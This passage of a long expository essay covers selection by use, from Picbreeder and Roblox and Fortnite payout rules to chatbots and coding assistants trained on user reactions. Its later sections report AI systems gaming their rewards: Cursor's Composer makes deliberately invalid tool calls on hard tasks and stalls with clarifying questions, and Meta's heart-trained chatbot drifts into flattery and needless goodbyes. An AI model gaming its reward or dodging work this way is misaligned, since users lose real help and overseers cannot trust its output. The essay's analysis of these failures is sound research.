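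Explicit selection can therefore support a much larger search than user fatigue is usually assumed to allow. If each selection took ten seconds, all 155,000 would have taken about 430 hours, spread over hundreds of people. This depends on users being able to judge a whole screen at a glance, which they can do with pictures but not with songs or game levels. In Gifbreeder, a recent successor described in *Limbomorphs* (2026), users also choose deliberately, but they breed animations.

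Picbreeder had more trouble than Galactic Arms Race finding people to do the selecting. The site had over 85,000 visits in its first three years but only about 500 registered users, and most visitors just looked at the pictures. One user published over 2,500 of the 7,500 pictures, and the ten most prolific users made more than half of the top-rated ones. The collection therefore largely reflects the tastes of a few enthusiasts. In Galactic Arms Race, everyone who played contributed to the selection, even if they had no interest in breeding guns.

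Users' enthusiasm also faded. Stanley counted almost 10,000 pictures after seven years in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, so users published about a third as many in the last four years as in the first three. Selection by use doesn't prevent this kind of decline, since Galactic Arms Race eventually lost its players too.

The program can also save people's attention by doing more work between choices. In the maze experiments by Woolley and Stanley, people made about 30 choices per solution, and each choice saved the program between 500 and 800 trials compared with an automatic search for new behaviors. The six participants already knew about evolutionary algorithms, so ordinary users might save fewer trials.

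### Handing the choice to a model

A system can also save human attention by having a model choose. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder in 2026 and replaced its users with vision-language models, which process pictures and text. Most of their runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At the start of a session, the model receives up to 100 published pictures, drawn equally from the top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and random ones. It branches one of them or starts from scratch. It then picks parents for 20 generations and publishes one picture. A separate copy of the model rates the published pictures. The researchers ran each version of the experiment six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

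Earle and colleagues describe their guidance to the model as minimal, but its instructions included evolving pictures that resemble familiar real-world objects, a goal Picbreeder's users weren't given. The researchers also fixed the length of each session instead of letting the model decide when to stop, because it had published too quickly in early trials.

They compared the results with the human collection on four measures:

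- Recall takes the names of 1,824 objects, finds the picture that best matches each one, and averages how close the matches are.
- Visual coverage picks 100 pictures that are as different as possible, then measures how far the most distant remaining picture is from its nearest neighbor among the 100. A higher score means a more varied collection.
- Semantic coverage does the same with one-sentence captions of the pictures.
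- Tree balance measures how evenly the lines of descent branch.

| Who chose | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
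| Model, memory of whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The standard version came close to the human users on recall, but its collection was hardly more varied than one made by random choices. The model kept branching from the same favorites and published many small variations on them, including foxes and fishbones. It also bred a car, by way of an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Every step after the bird was already related to cars, whereas people had reached their car from a frog.

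Replacing a quarter of the model's choices within a session with random actions made the pictures more varied without reducing recall. With more random actions, the pictures became harder to recognize. When every choice within a session was random and the model decided only what to branch and how to rate it, recall fell to 0.082, barely above the 0.080 for fully random choices. Choosing good starting points evidently achieved little without deliberate choices within the session, which is a reason to doubt that branch counts alone could guide such a search.

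More memory was not consistently better. The standard version remembered one previous step. Without memory, the model often published duplicates. With a memory of ten steps, it produced large numbers of nearly identical soda cans seen from above. Remembering the whole session restored most of the variety, but the researchers also told this version to publish something new, so the instruction may have caused the improvement.

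To imitate a crowd of different users, the researchers gave each session a personality from a pool that another model had written. A pool of ten didn't help. Sessions with one personality, which called for the red of terracotta, filled part of the collection with plain reddish squares. A pool of 1,000 produced much more variety and slightly exceeded the human score on semantic coverage.

That score probably overstates how good the pictures were. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the collections with many personalities were noisy patterns that the researchers couldn't interpret. Gemini both chose the pictures and wrote the captions, so a pattern that looked meaningful only to Gemini could have raised the score. Earle and colleagues suggest using human judges in future work, which would help show whether this happened.

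Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model the researchers tried, scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its choices became fixated on mushrooms, though other newer models might choose better. The main obstacle is getting a model to have interests as varied and changeable as those of Picbreeder's users. Cost is a smaller one. The researchers estimate that about 10,000 pictures with full memory would cost around $10,000, or a dollar per picture and about five cents per choice.

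### What the networks look like inside

The way people bred these pictures may also have affected the networks that draw them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to draw the Picbreeder skull. They used gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. The two skulls look the same, but the networks produce them very differently.

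In the Picbreeder network, the same nodes produce both sides of the skull, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense. Mutations also change weights, so a network whose weights control whole features is more likely to have offspring worth choosing.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetric before they looked like faces, and looked like faces before they looked like skulls, so each new feature could build on the earlier ones. The trained network learned the finished picture directly. But they analyzed only three Picbreeder pictures in depth, and they don't know how much of the effect came from the way NEAT builds up its networks.

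Later work suggests that this kind of structure can also arise without human choice. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Some of the symmetry came back, so the wiring accounts for part of the effect. In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a second network penalized irregular patterns during training, and this produced more orderly networks without anyone choosing pictures. Earle and colleagues examined a skull that their models had bred. Changing the weights of the skull's network altered the image fairly smoothly, but no single weight neatly controlled the mouth or an eye.

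Nobody appears to have tested whether selection by use produces networks like Picbreeder's. The guns of Galactic Arms Race would be good to test, since the server saved more than 5,000 of them. There is a small hint in the Weapons Lab, where changing a weight usually left a spread gun recognizable as a spread gun. A proper test would change the weights of the saved guns one at a time and compare the results with those for guns bred from randomly picked parents.

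## Commercial games in which time played decides what is made or shown

Fortnite and Roblox apply selection by use to whole games. Users of both platforms build games for other people to play, and the platforms rely heavily on play data to decide which games to show and what to pay their makers. In Fortnite, an online shooter from Epic Games, these games are called islands. Human creators supply the variation, and they also provide the inheritance when they update their own games and copy what worked in other people's.

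These payments are large enough to influence what people make. Epic paid creators $352 million in 2024 (Epic Games, *Fortnite Engagement Payout Estimates Now Available*). By September 2025 it had paid a total of $722 million for 11.2 billion hours of play (Epic Games, *Fortnite Developers Will Soon Be Able to Sell In-Game Items*, 2025), or about 6 cents an hour. The total had passed $1 billion by June 2026 (PocketGamer.biz, *Unreal Engine for Fortnite creator payouts surpass $1bn*, 2026), and user-made games took up 47% of all hours played in Fortnite that May, up from 38% a year earlier. Roblox creators earned over $1.5 billion in 2025 (Roblox, 2026), though that includes income from items they sold to players.

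### How Fortnite divides its pool

Epic puts 40% of its net revenue from Fortnite's item shop and most other real-money purchases into a monthly pool. Epic Games' *Engagement Payout in Fortnite Creative* lists five things that earn an island a share:

- active playtime
- players who return to the island on later days
- playtime within a week before or after a player spends money in the item shop
- new players whom the island brings to Fortnite
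- players who come back after more than six months away

Epic's own islands share in the pool too. Only players who have at some point made a real-money purchase count toward the payments.

Epic doesn't publish the weights, so a creator can't calculate what an extra minute is worth in general. The reward for a new or returning player is clearer, because the creator gets 75% of what that player contributes to the pool over six months. Suppose a new player arrives through an island's direct link and spends $50 in the item shop, after taxes and fees. The creator gets

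0.75 × 0.40 × $50 = $15.

If the player instead finds islands by browsing Discover, Fortnite's menu of games, Epic splits the $15 according to playtime on the first day. If the player spends 30 minutes on one island and 60 on another, the first island gets a third, or $5. If the player spends 60 minutes on each, it gets half, or $7.50. The extra 30 minutes earn the first island $2.50, while half an hour of play earns an average of about 3 cents across all islands. Creators therefore have a strong reason to prolong a newcomer's first visit. In the forum thread under Epic Games' *Updated Engagement Payout Formula with User Acquisition Rewards*, one creator objected that an island could collect this reward for six months just because a player attracted by Epic's own marketing tried it once.

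Epic has several times changed what it pays creators for. In 2023 it added time played and gave less weight to attracting and retaining players until creators had better tools for doing either (Epic Games, *Fortnite Engagement Payout Update*). That November it began to count playtime close to a purchase (Epic Games, *Engagement Payout Formula Update November 2023*, 2023). In July 2024 it gave more weight to attracting players again (Epic Games, *Engagement Payout Formula Update*, 2024).

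Epic introduced the 75% reward in November 2025. At the same time, it stopped counting players who had never paid and began measuring whether players returned to a particular island rather than to Fortnite in general. It also started selling places in a sponsored row of Discover. Since January 9, 2026, creators have been able to sell items inside their islands. After store fees, they keep all of the proceeds until the end of January 2027 and half after that. This income depends on what players spend, not on how long they play.

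### What ten minutes earn on Roblox

On July 24, 2025, Roblox introduced Creator Rewards, replacing a program that paid creators according to how subscribers divided their time. Roblox said creators couldn't tell which of their actions raised their earnings under the old program. According to Roblox's *Creator Rewards*, a game now earns 5 Robux, the platform's currency, for each "Active Spender" who plays it for at least 10 minutes in a day. An Active Spender is an established user who has spent at least $9.99 on the platform in the past 60 days.

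The game must also be one of the first three the person opens that day. Roblox's *Introducing Creator Rewards* explains that paying only the first game would have favored the biggest games too heavily, while games after the third were less likely to be the reason the person visited Roblox.

Creators can exchange Robux for $0.0038 each, up from $0.0035 before a change that All Things How (2025) reported, so a qualifying day of play is worth 1.9 cents. Suppose 10,000 Active Spenders play a game, and it is always among the first three games they open.

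| Minutes per day | Days per month | Robux per month | Dollars per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 10 | 10 | 500,000 | $1,900 |
| 60 | 10 | 500,000 | $1,900 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,000,000 | $3,800 |

A game that keeps people playing for 8 minutes would earn $1,900 more a month if it kept them for 10, but extending the session to 60 minutes would earn nothing more directly. The payment doubles if the same players come back twice as often, so the scheme rewards a daily habit more than a long session.

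A creator can earn much more by bringing new or returning players to Roblox. The reward is 35% of the first $100 that such a player spends anywhere on the platform within 60 days. The maximum of $35 equals the reward for about 1,840 qualifying days of play. The player has to arrive through the game's link or by searching for its name, and play for at least 10 minutes that day. The game must also average at least 100 daily users over the next 60 days.

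### How the platforms rank games

A game can't earn anything from players who never see it, so the ranking may affect creators more than the payment rules. Roblox's homepage has a personalized list called Recommended For You. As of June 2026, according to Roblox's *Discovery*, four signals mattered most:

- how often people play a game after seeing it in the list
- how often they leave within the first three minutes
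- how many days they play
- how long they play, up to 60 minutes a day

Playing with friends and spending Robux counted for less. Roblox ranked each game using only the behavior of people who had found it through the list, so that a creator could not buy a better rank with advertising.

According to Epic Games' *How Discover Works in Fortnite*, Fortnite's Discover uses many of the same signals, including average session length, early exits and return visits. It also counts how many people are currently playing an island, which favors islands that are already popular. To give new islands a chance, Epic tests each one in Discover for up to two weeks.

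Roblox averages its signals per user so that small games can compete with large ones, but an average can hide a small group of very satisfied players. If 10% of the people who try a complicated strategy game play for an hour and the rest leave after two minutes, the average is 7.8 minutes, about half that of a game that everybody plays for 15 minutes and forgets. The developer of Empire Clash described this problem in the replies to *Boost Your Discovery by Building Games People Want to Play*, a post by Roblox's chief growth officer, Ciancutti. The developer said that most newcomers left early, while those who liked the game stayed for a long time and spent a lot. Roblox's recommendations of the game had fallen by almost half since late February, although its statistics hadn't changed.

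Personalization should help, since Roblox tries to show each game to people who will like it. Players in another thread, under Roblox's *Recommended For You Algorithm Improvements That Better Value Long-Term Retention*, doubted that it worked. One had played only science fiction and military games for nearly two decades and kept marking other kinds as "Not Interested", but Roblox kept showing new ones. These are a few complaints on a forum where unhappy people are the most likely to post.

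### Idle games, bots and copies

When playing time earns creators money, they can increase it by making games that people leave running. Fortnite players can earn experience points on islands and use them to unlock rewards elsewhere, and some creators advertised islands as good places to collect points while "AFK" (away from the keyboard). Players who leave an island running for the points may have no interest in the island itself. Sportskeeda's *AFK, XP, Coin farm, Coin slide, and images of Fortnite coins* describes Epic's decision to remove names and images that advertised islands this way, so that players could make a more informed choice.

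In 2025 Epic also began disconnecting players who had been idle for 15 minutes. In the thread *Feedback on 15-Minute AFK Disconnection in UEFN*, creators objected that bots would easily get around the limit and that it would mostly hurt legitimate idle games, in which a farm or business keeps growing while the player does nothing. One wrote that the change discouraged "the most effective forms of engagement". The objection was reasonable for idle games, since waiting is part of what their fans enjoy.

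Both platforms limit how much a long session can help a game's ranking. Roblox stops counting after 60 minutes a day "to foster sustainably fun sessions", while Epic stops at 120 minutes per session to keep unusually long sessions from distorting its averages. A creator of tycoon games, which are often slow and partly idle, worried about the signals. A staff member replied in Roblox's *Boost Your Discovery with the Improved Recommended For You Algorithm* that a game could do well with either a few long visits or many short ones.

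Some of the minutes played came from bots. Epic sued two island makers and banned them from Fortnite for using bots to inflate their player counts, according to Aftermath's *Epic Games Suing Two Fortnite Island Makers Over Inflated Bot Engagement*. Epic also cited fraud as its reason for ignoring players who have never paid, since a fraudster now has to make a purchase on every fake account.

That remedy also excludes real players. A creator from Latin America wrote in the November 2025 thread that players there often play every day but rarely buy anything, so under the new formula a creator's work for them "is worth zero". Another reported a drop from $1,000 a week to $300 despite having many real players. Roblox's daily reward has a similar effect, because it counts only people who have spent money recently. In both programs, creators who want to be paid for play have little reason to make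 games for people who can't afford to spend.

Copying a hit is another easy way to attract players. Epic's and Roblox's rules suggest that it became common, though neither company says how common. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) records that in March 2026 Epic banned creators from publishing multiple copies of an island to manipulate visibility or engagement, and clarified that they may not copy other developers' islands. Epic also shows very similar islands less often, and human reviewers can remove them from Discover because they reduce variety and crowd out other people's work. Roblox likewise demotes games that closely resemble existing ones.

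Both companies allow some imitation. Epic lets creators reuse code and devices from earlier islands, and Roblox advises its creators to add something of their own when they follow a trend. These policies discourage exact copies but allow altered ones, which are more useful to a search because they may improve on the original.

### A few hits, but new ones

In *Roblox Rebuilt Its Discovery Algorithm*, Warneford (2026), who runs a games consultancy, tracked the 20 most visited Roblox games from July 2024 to December 2025. Warneford reports that games at least two years old received 84% of the top 20's visits before Roblox launched Recommended For You worldwide in March 2025, and 18% six months later. Growth in the newer games alone probably can't explain this drop. If the older games had kept all their visits, total visits to the top 20 would have had to grow almost fivefold, but Roblox's daily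 users grew by only 70% over the year.

Roblox grew to 151.5 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, and Game World Observer attributes much of that growth to Grow a Garden, Steal a Brainrot and 99 Nights in the Forest. These games might have displaced older ones under the previous algorithm too. Warneford's comparison of the periods before and after the launch can't separate the effect of the new algorithm from the effect of these games. Roblox could have tested this by keeping the old recommendations for a random group of users.

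One of the three games is about gardening, another about stealing characters based on absurd internet memes, and the third about surviving in a forest. Many people evidently wanted to play them. A creator replying to Ciancutti in 2026 was glad to have played far more games outside their usual genre in the preceding months.

The new games replaced the old ones at the top, but the group at the top did not grow much. The 1,000 most successful Roblox developers earned an average of $1.1 million each in the year to September 2025, or $1.1 billion in total. That is roughly 70% of what all creators earned in 2025, though the two periods don't quite match. Other creators complained to Ciancutti that the same handful of games filled the homepage, the charts and the search results.

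Both companies partly compensate by having staff choose games for two lists, Roblox's Standout Games and Epic's Picks, with a preference for novelty. Since June 8, 2026, Roblox has also given creators of eligible "novel games" a 42% higher exchange rate on what American adults spend in them. Roblox says these players want deeper gameplay and more distinctive visuals. The size of the bonus suggests that the ordinary signals had not produced enough such games.

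### Which kind of use to count

In June 2026 Roblox extended the period over which it measures play from 7 days to 28. Its tests had shown that giving too much weight to short-term engagement could favor games with exciting thumbnails that players didn't value for long. According to Roblox's *Optimizing Discovery* (2026), these games were displacing better ones and reducing long-term engagement. The change made Roblox significantly better at finding games that people returned to, and increased daily users and engagement across the platform.

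This is good evidence that the choice of signal affects which games win, and that an early signal can mislead. It doesn't show that players were more satisfied, because Roblox judged the new measure of use by other measures of use.

Bookings, the value of what customers buy from Roblox, grew by only 8% in the second quarter. Roblox (2026) told shareholders that this was mainly because players had moved from the viral hits of 2025 to games that earned less per hour. The company said the new ranking had also contributed, by promoting games that retained players "at the expense of near term monetization".

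That summer, Ciancutti announced that Roblox was testing a version that would also recognize games in which players "find value in making purchases". Roblox would still recommend games that did well only on retention, but it might show games more widely if they also did well on purchases. It planned to introduce the change in late August or early September.

Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) reports that third-quarter bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier and daily users were down 9%. It is unclear from these figures whether the June change was a mistake, because 2025 had exceptional hits and new safety measures had also reduced engagement. But the summer announcement suggests that it is hard for a company that depends on players' spending to treat play purely as evidence of what people like.

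### Tuning difficulty to keep people playing

Electronic Arts had already tested a more direct form of engagement optimization, in which a program adjusts the game itself. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue et al., 2017) models a player's progress through a series of levels. After each attempt, the player wins and moves on, loses and tries again, or quits. The program uses the chances of quitting in each situation to set the difficulty that maximizes how long the player is likely to stay.

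The best difficulty depends on how much of the game is left. Suppose a player has a 5% chance of quitting after a win and a 10% chance after a loss, and would win the second try. If the later levels offer 50 more attempts on average, the expected number of further attempts is

after a win: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5

after a loss: 0.90 × (1 + 47.5) = 43.7.

The program should therefore let the player win. But if the later levels offer only 5 more attempts, a win leads to 4.75 further attempts on average, and a loss leads to 0.90 × (1 + 4.75) ≈ 5.2. The program should then make the player lose, even though a loss is twice as likely to make them quit, because the extra attempt adds playing time without using up a level.

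Electronic Arts compared the adjusted and unadjusted versions in live games and found that adjustment increased engagement by up to 9%, with no clear effect on spending. Unlike most of the evidence from Fortnite and Roblox, this result was controlled, and it shows that play data can help a company increase play. Like Roblox, however, Electronic Arts judged success by use alone.

In 2020 a group of players sued Electronic Arts in California, alleging that it used such a system in its sports games to sell more packs of random athletes. The company denied that the technology had ever been in those games, and the group dropped the case in 2021.

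### Whether the games now breed themselves

Creators on Fortnite and Roblox use play data to revise their games themselves. If a dashboard shows that many players leave within a minute, for example, they change the opening and see whether fewer leave. Both companies encourage this, though Ciancutti also advises creators not to chase any single number. Neither platform appears to breed new games automatically from play data, as Galactic Arms Race did with guns.

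Roblox's personalization of thumbnails comes closest to an automatic system. A creator supplies several images for a game, and Roblox chooses which one to show each person. Roblox planned to test choosing images by how often people play the game after seeing them. That could favor the most exciting image over the most accurate one, although a game that disappoints people would lose rank because they left early. The program only chooses among the images, so the creator still has to supply new ones.

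AI is making new candidates much easier to produce, however. Roblox's Build tool makes a game from a written prompt. Mobilegamer.biz reported that by October 2026, after a limited launch in four countries, the tool had attracted 500,000 users, who had published more than 70,000 games. Roblox's chief executive said that two of the platform's hits that quarter were "created almost entirely with AI". Build works from a creator's requests, not from players' behavior, but a creator could already connect the two by copying a game's retention figures into the next prompt.

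## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on what users do

Creators on Roblox and Fortnite have to study play data and change their games themselves, but companies that run chatbots and coding assistants can train their models directly on users' behavior. The model that produces the outputs then learns which ones get the desired response from users.

### A generator that learns

In Galactic Arms Race, firing determined which guns became parents, but the mutations were random. The game kept no record of which changes to a network players had liked, so it could not use those preferences to guide later mutations.

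A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one. Training on user behavior shifts these probabilities toward outputs that users responded to. The training algorithm calculates which way to change each weight, whereas mutation changes weights at random and players reject the bad results.

All of a language model's replies come from the same weights, so training on one user's behavior can slightly change the replies everyone gets. In Galactic Arms Race, by contrast, firing a spread gun does nothing for an unrelated line of guns. A language model can also learn to do something only in situations where doing so raises the reward.

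The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

The system then turns the action into a reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

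0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Finally, the algorithm calculates how each weight affected the probability of the suggestion and adjusts the weights in proportion to the reward. An acceptance makes similar suggestions more likely, and a rejection makes them less likely but has a third of the effect. This method, called a policy gradient, needs reactions to the current model's outputs, so after each update Cursor has to release the new model and collect fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025.

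Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of reactions to learn from. When reactions are rarer, a company can train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. The main model can then raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes as well as by pleasing users.

### Longer chats and return visits at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chats more engaging. They trained reward models on 50 million partial conversations. One model predicted whether the user would keep chatting after a reply, another whether the user would keep the reply rather than regenerate it, and a third whether both would happen.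 The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

The chatbot didn't learn from the scores, so this was selection without inheritance, which limited how far the chatbot's behavior could change. If 1% of drafts end on a cliffhanger, then at most 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of the replies shown can end on one, even if the reward model always scores cliffhangers highest. If Chai had retrained the chatbot to write like its winning drafts and repeated the process, the share could have reached 15% in the second round, 47% in the third and 92% in the fourth.

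Chai compared the three reward models with the plain chatbot over 30 days, using separate groups of new users. According to the paper, its tests had about 10,000 users per group.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average chat length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

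The changes are relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version raised that to about 13%.

Rewarding continued chat produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in return visits. A bot may prolong a chat with questions and cliffhangers without making users want to come back, while regenerating a reply shows that the user disliked it. This is only a guess, because Irvine and colleagues don't describe how the chosen replies differed. The margins of error on the return figures are about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the first two models is probably real, but the advantage of combining the signals over using regeneration alone could be due to chance.

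Another model, trained to predict users' star ratings, increased chat length by at most 10%. It could hardly have done better than the rival model, because the test measured chat length and the rival was trained to predict whether chats continued.

Chai measured no side effects. Its researchers also left every chat of more than 100 messages out of the average, because a few very long conversations made it unstable. On one day in October 2022, about 6,400 of the app's 531,044 conversations had more than 500 messages. It would be especially useful to know whether the people in those conversations were glad they had kept going.

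Chat length also depended on things other than what the bot wrote. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, chats became 3% shorter.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta went further and trained the chatbot itself on users' heart reactions. Users of its Meta AI assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. A heart falls between use and a rating, because the user deliberately shows approval but does so without being asked, and may mean it as a friendly way to end the chat rather than a judgment of the reply.

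Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores predicted the changes in hearts that Meta observed, with a correlation of 0.95.

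The researchers then trained three chatbots, varying only the weight that training gave to predicted hearts and keeping the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. They tested each chatbot on at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
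| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts, but it began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Even the version with a weight of 0.1 answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

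Meta's users often gave hearts at the end of a chat, and replies containing "bye" had received them twice as often as the average reply. Training on hearts therefore made goodbyes more common, although the goodbye had often not caused the heart. Chai's signal, by contrast, rewarded replies that kept the chat going.

The extra goodbyes account for little of the gain. Goodbyes became about two percentage points more common, so even if each extra one doubled the chance of a heart, they would have added only about 2% to the total. The researchers attribute the main change to a more cheerful tone, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so a rise in hearts does not show that the answers were more accurate.

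To fix this, Meta put less weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, but the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. Hearts rose by 9.7%, with a margin of error that puts the increase between almost nothing and 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although many came from the same people. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye where the user expects one.

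The paper doesn't report whether users returned more often to the versions trained on hearts. Hearts and return visits may be linked only because people who like the assistant give more hearts and also come back more often.

Another Meta project, begun in January 2024, explicitly aimed to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbot and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with it.

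Meta took its main training reward from paid annotators because behavioral signals were too easy to game. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. They rarely gave one to a clarifying question, even when the question led to a better answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Meta used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only to help rank candidate replies for its training data.

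Version 12 showed that optimizing too hard for a reward model's score can reduce the engagement it is meant to increase. The reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and emoji use had jumped. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

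Correcting the reward may not remove such a habit. When Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of them per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation and exaggerating it.

### Code that programmers accept

Accepting a suggestion seems a better signal than prolonging a chat, but it favors short suggestions. Suppose each line of a suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being right. A programmer who accepts only correct code will accept a one-line suggestion 90% of the time and a seven-line one only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time, though the longer one saves more work.

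Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested this with data from 535 programmers who used GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. They trained a model to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, then had it choose among shortened versions of correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, its top choice in more than 60 problems was a fragment from the first fifth of the solution. In at least 40, it was only the first token, a word or part of a word. Copilot's tendency to show short suggestions may have contributed to this.

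GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports the same problem in practice. The company originally optimized Copilot for acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began counting how many characters programmers accepted and kept. A new model raised that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of the model overcorrected by padding code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

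Cursor's Tab has a different safeguard, since its reward takes the size of a suggestion into account. In September 2025 Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01.

If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Tab improved mainly by interrupting people less. That is useful, but a reader who saw only the acceptance rate might think Tab was doing 28% more of the work. Cursor doesn't say how many users were in the comparison or whether it was randomized.

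### Code that programmers keep

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects users' responses, updates the model, checks it against standard tests and releases the new version, all in about five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

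These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in complaints.

The training also produced two ways of gaming the reward. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point and the chance of success is 30%, an honest attempt earns −0.4 points on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

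The other case was harder to spot because asking the user a clarifying question is sometimes the right thing to do. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate. The company says the rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

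Random mutation could in principle have produced either trick. But making broken calls only on hard tasks requires a rule that links a task's difficulty to the way to avoid a penalty. Training can build such a rule from thousands of small corrections.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to get something done, than in a simulation. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true but not very reassuring, since the reward didn't capture what users wanted in either of these cases. They argue more convincingly that each failure works like a bug report, showing what needs to be fixed, though this is true only if somebody notices the failure.

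### A task gives the signal an outside check

Programmers want working code for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. Bad code wastes their time, so they have reason to delete it. Someone chatting for company has no comparable test of whether another hour was worthwhile, and may have stayed because the chat was good or just because it was hard to leave.

The difference also affects how easily a company can detect gaming. When Composer avoided editing, it was visibly doing less of what users had asked. If Chai's bot had lengthened chats with cliffhangers, Chai's main measure would have improved.

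Code's survival is still imperfect evidence of its quality. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but a bug may take weeks to appear. Programmers also have little reason to delete a useless comment, because it doesn't break anything.

Whether a suggestion is accepted also depends partly on the programmer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analyzes 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects that had accepted more suggestions in the past. In a smaller study of 21 programmers by Mozannar and colleagues, knowing the programmer's current activity raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. A model trained on acceptance may therefore learn partly whom to interrupt and when. That is useful for deciding whether to show a suggestion, but much less useful for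 judging the code's quality.

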